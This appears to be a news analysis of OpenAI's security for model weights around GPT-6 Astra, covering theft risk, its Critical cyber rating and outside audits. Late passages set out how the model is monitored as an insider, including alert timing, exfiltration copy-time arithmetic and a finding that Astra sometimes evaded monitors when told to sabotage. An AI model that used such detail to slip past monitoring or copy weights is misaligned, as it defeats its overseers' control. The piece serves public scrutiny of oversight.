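OpenAI announced on 2 November that it was planning another sprint, in which researchers from the security company Cathedral would use OpenAI's models to attack the company's defences, but it had not set a date. OpenAI also plans to more than quadruple its rewards for outsiders who report critical flaws.

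OpenAI has not published results for any of these measures, such as how many people lost access to the weights or how often simulated attacks succeeded in copying them. The public evidence therefore comes mostly from failures, which makes the measures look less effective than they are, because a theft they prevented would not have made the news.

### The most targeted company and the race

OpenAI spokesperson Elana Widmann told Reuters that the company was one of the most targeted organisations in the world and therefore spent heavily on security. She said its recent actions "show that programme doing its job" by identifying risks and responding to them.

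Her first point is believable. OpenAI owns some of the world's most valuable software, and the suspected Chinese group SweetSpecter had already tried to get into its employees' computers. Staff also found the recorder in the conference room about two days after somebody allegedly put it there, which gives her some support. But a company that attracts more attacks needs better security than others, so heavy spending does not show that OpenAI spent enough. She also did not say how much it spent.

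Will DePue, the former researcher, is more sceptical. In a post on X quoted by AsiaOne, he wrote that competition is so intense that AI leaders care more about moving fast than about being secure, "even from our greatest national adversaries".

DePue's claim is about priorities, so the best test is what leaders do when security would slow them down. The executives who answered two employees' warning about model testing in 2026 chose speed, but after the attack on Hugging Face they chose security, at least for a while. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in part of the training of its newest models and admits "great cost and delays to frontier research". This counts against the strongest version of DePue's claim, that AI leaders cannot slow down at all. It is consistent with a weaker version, that they slow down only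 after an embarrassing failure, when a thief might already have a copy of the weights.

The framework also says OpenAI may lower its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, find that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce it. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the competitor's. These conditions are sensible, but the clause still ties OpenAI's standard partly to that of its least careful rival. OpenAI did not invoke the clause in its August and September announcements about Astra, which became GPT-6 Astra.

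### A model rated Critical

The theft of GPT-4 would mainly have hurt OpenAI, but a stolen copy of GPT-6 Astra could hurt many other people. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test in which Astra found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on a computer when the browser opened a file. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI rated the model Critical for cyberattacks, the first time it had given any model that rating.

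Customers can use only part of this ability. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test in which the model had to write working demonstrations of attacks. It completed 2.4 per cent of the tasks with its normal safeguards, and 92 per cent under a programme for approved security specialists that relaxes some of them. Someone who stole the model would not be bound by the safeguards, so the higher figure better indicates what they could do with it.

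The framework required OpenAI to halt development of such a model until it had specified suitable controls. Some outsiders thought this should have happened earlier, with the models that attacked Hugging Face. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI told Nolan that at least one of them looked Critical to him. Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, agreed, based on a plain reading of the definition. But he pointed out that the definition requires a model to exploit flaws "of all severity levels", and that the flaws in this attack might not qualify. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the rating. It has since said it had rated GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models, as High.

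OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that the company could no longer rule out a Critical rating for Astra. OpenAI was adding encryption and other protection for the weights, and pausing any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the stricter rules. It kept its largest training run on hold until 28 August and released Astra on 3 September.

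The halt was only partial, as some training and testing of Astra continued through August under the new controls while OpenAI was still deciding what those controls should be. The company can argue that the duty to halt began only with the formal rating in September, by which time its requirements were in place. That probably satisfies the letter of the rule. However, OpenAI had expected to update the framework before reaching Critical, and it does not seem to have done so in time. On 18 August it wrote only that it would "evolve" the framework, and two weeks later it rated Astra by the April 2025 definition.

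Outsiders therefore have no published Critical standard to compare with OpenAI's security, only a description of its measures. The company encrypts Astra's checkpoints, which are saved copies of the weights, and has tightened access to them. Programs that run untrusted code must run it in isolation, and breaking into one should not be enough to reach the internet. OpenAI has also reduced "standing privileges", which are permissions that people or programs hold even when they don't need them.

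If these measures work as described, they would make the theft Saunders warned of considerably harder. Encryption prevents someone who copies the stored file from using it without the key. But the model cannot run unless a program decrypts the weights, and encryption does less against someone who controls such a program. The protection therefore depends on who can change those programs and who holds the keys, which OpenAI has not disclosed.

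The model is now also a kind of insider, because it works within OpenAI's systems and can attack them. OpenAI monitors it with other AI systems, which use roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the work they monitor. It aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to show that it was a false alarm before they are expected to pause the work. Copying a two-terabyte file at one gigabit per second takes about four and a half hours, so a pause within an hour would interrupt it. At ten gigabits per second the copy would finish in 27 minutes, so the monitoring is useful only if the limits on outgoing data also work.

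The monitors can miss things too. They rely partly on the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes avoid detection when testers told it to carry out sabotage. OpenAI also reported that, in its tests, Astra was much more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to respect security restrictions.

Outsiders can check very little of this. In the framework, OpenAI promises regular audits by outside firms and public summaries of the findings, but it does not appear to have published a summary for the systems that hold Astra's weights. The framework also mentions standards such as ISO 27001 and SOC 2, under which auditors examine whether a company runs a sound security programme within an agreed scope. Even a genuine certificate of this kind may not show how many engineers could copy a particular model.

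Some outsiders have closer access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would work on site. They will evaluate how the models behave and whether the safeguards and monitoring work, which is more relevant to escape by a model than to theft by a person. Cathedral's researchers will look for ways to break in, but they will do so as OpenAI's partners, and OpenAI has not promised to publish their findings.

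Nolan describes the framework as a voluntary commitment, which it was in 2023, but under SB 53 California's attorney general can now seek penalties if a large developer breaks its published security rules. The attorney general would first have to learn of the failure, most likely from an employee or the company itself. An auditor could do more for public confidence by publishing how many people can obtain a usable copy of Astra's weights and which of RAND's classes of attacker the defences stopped in a test. The report would not have to reveal how the defences work.
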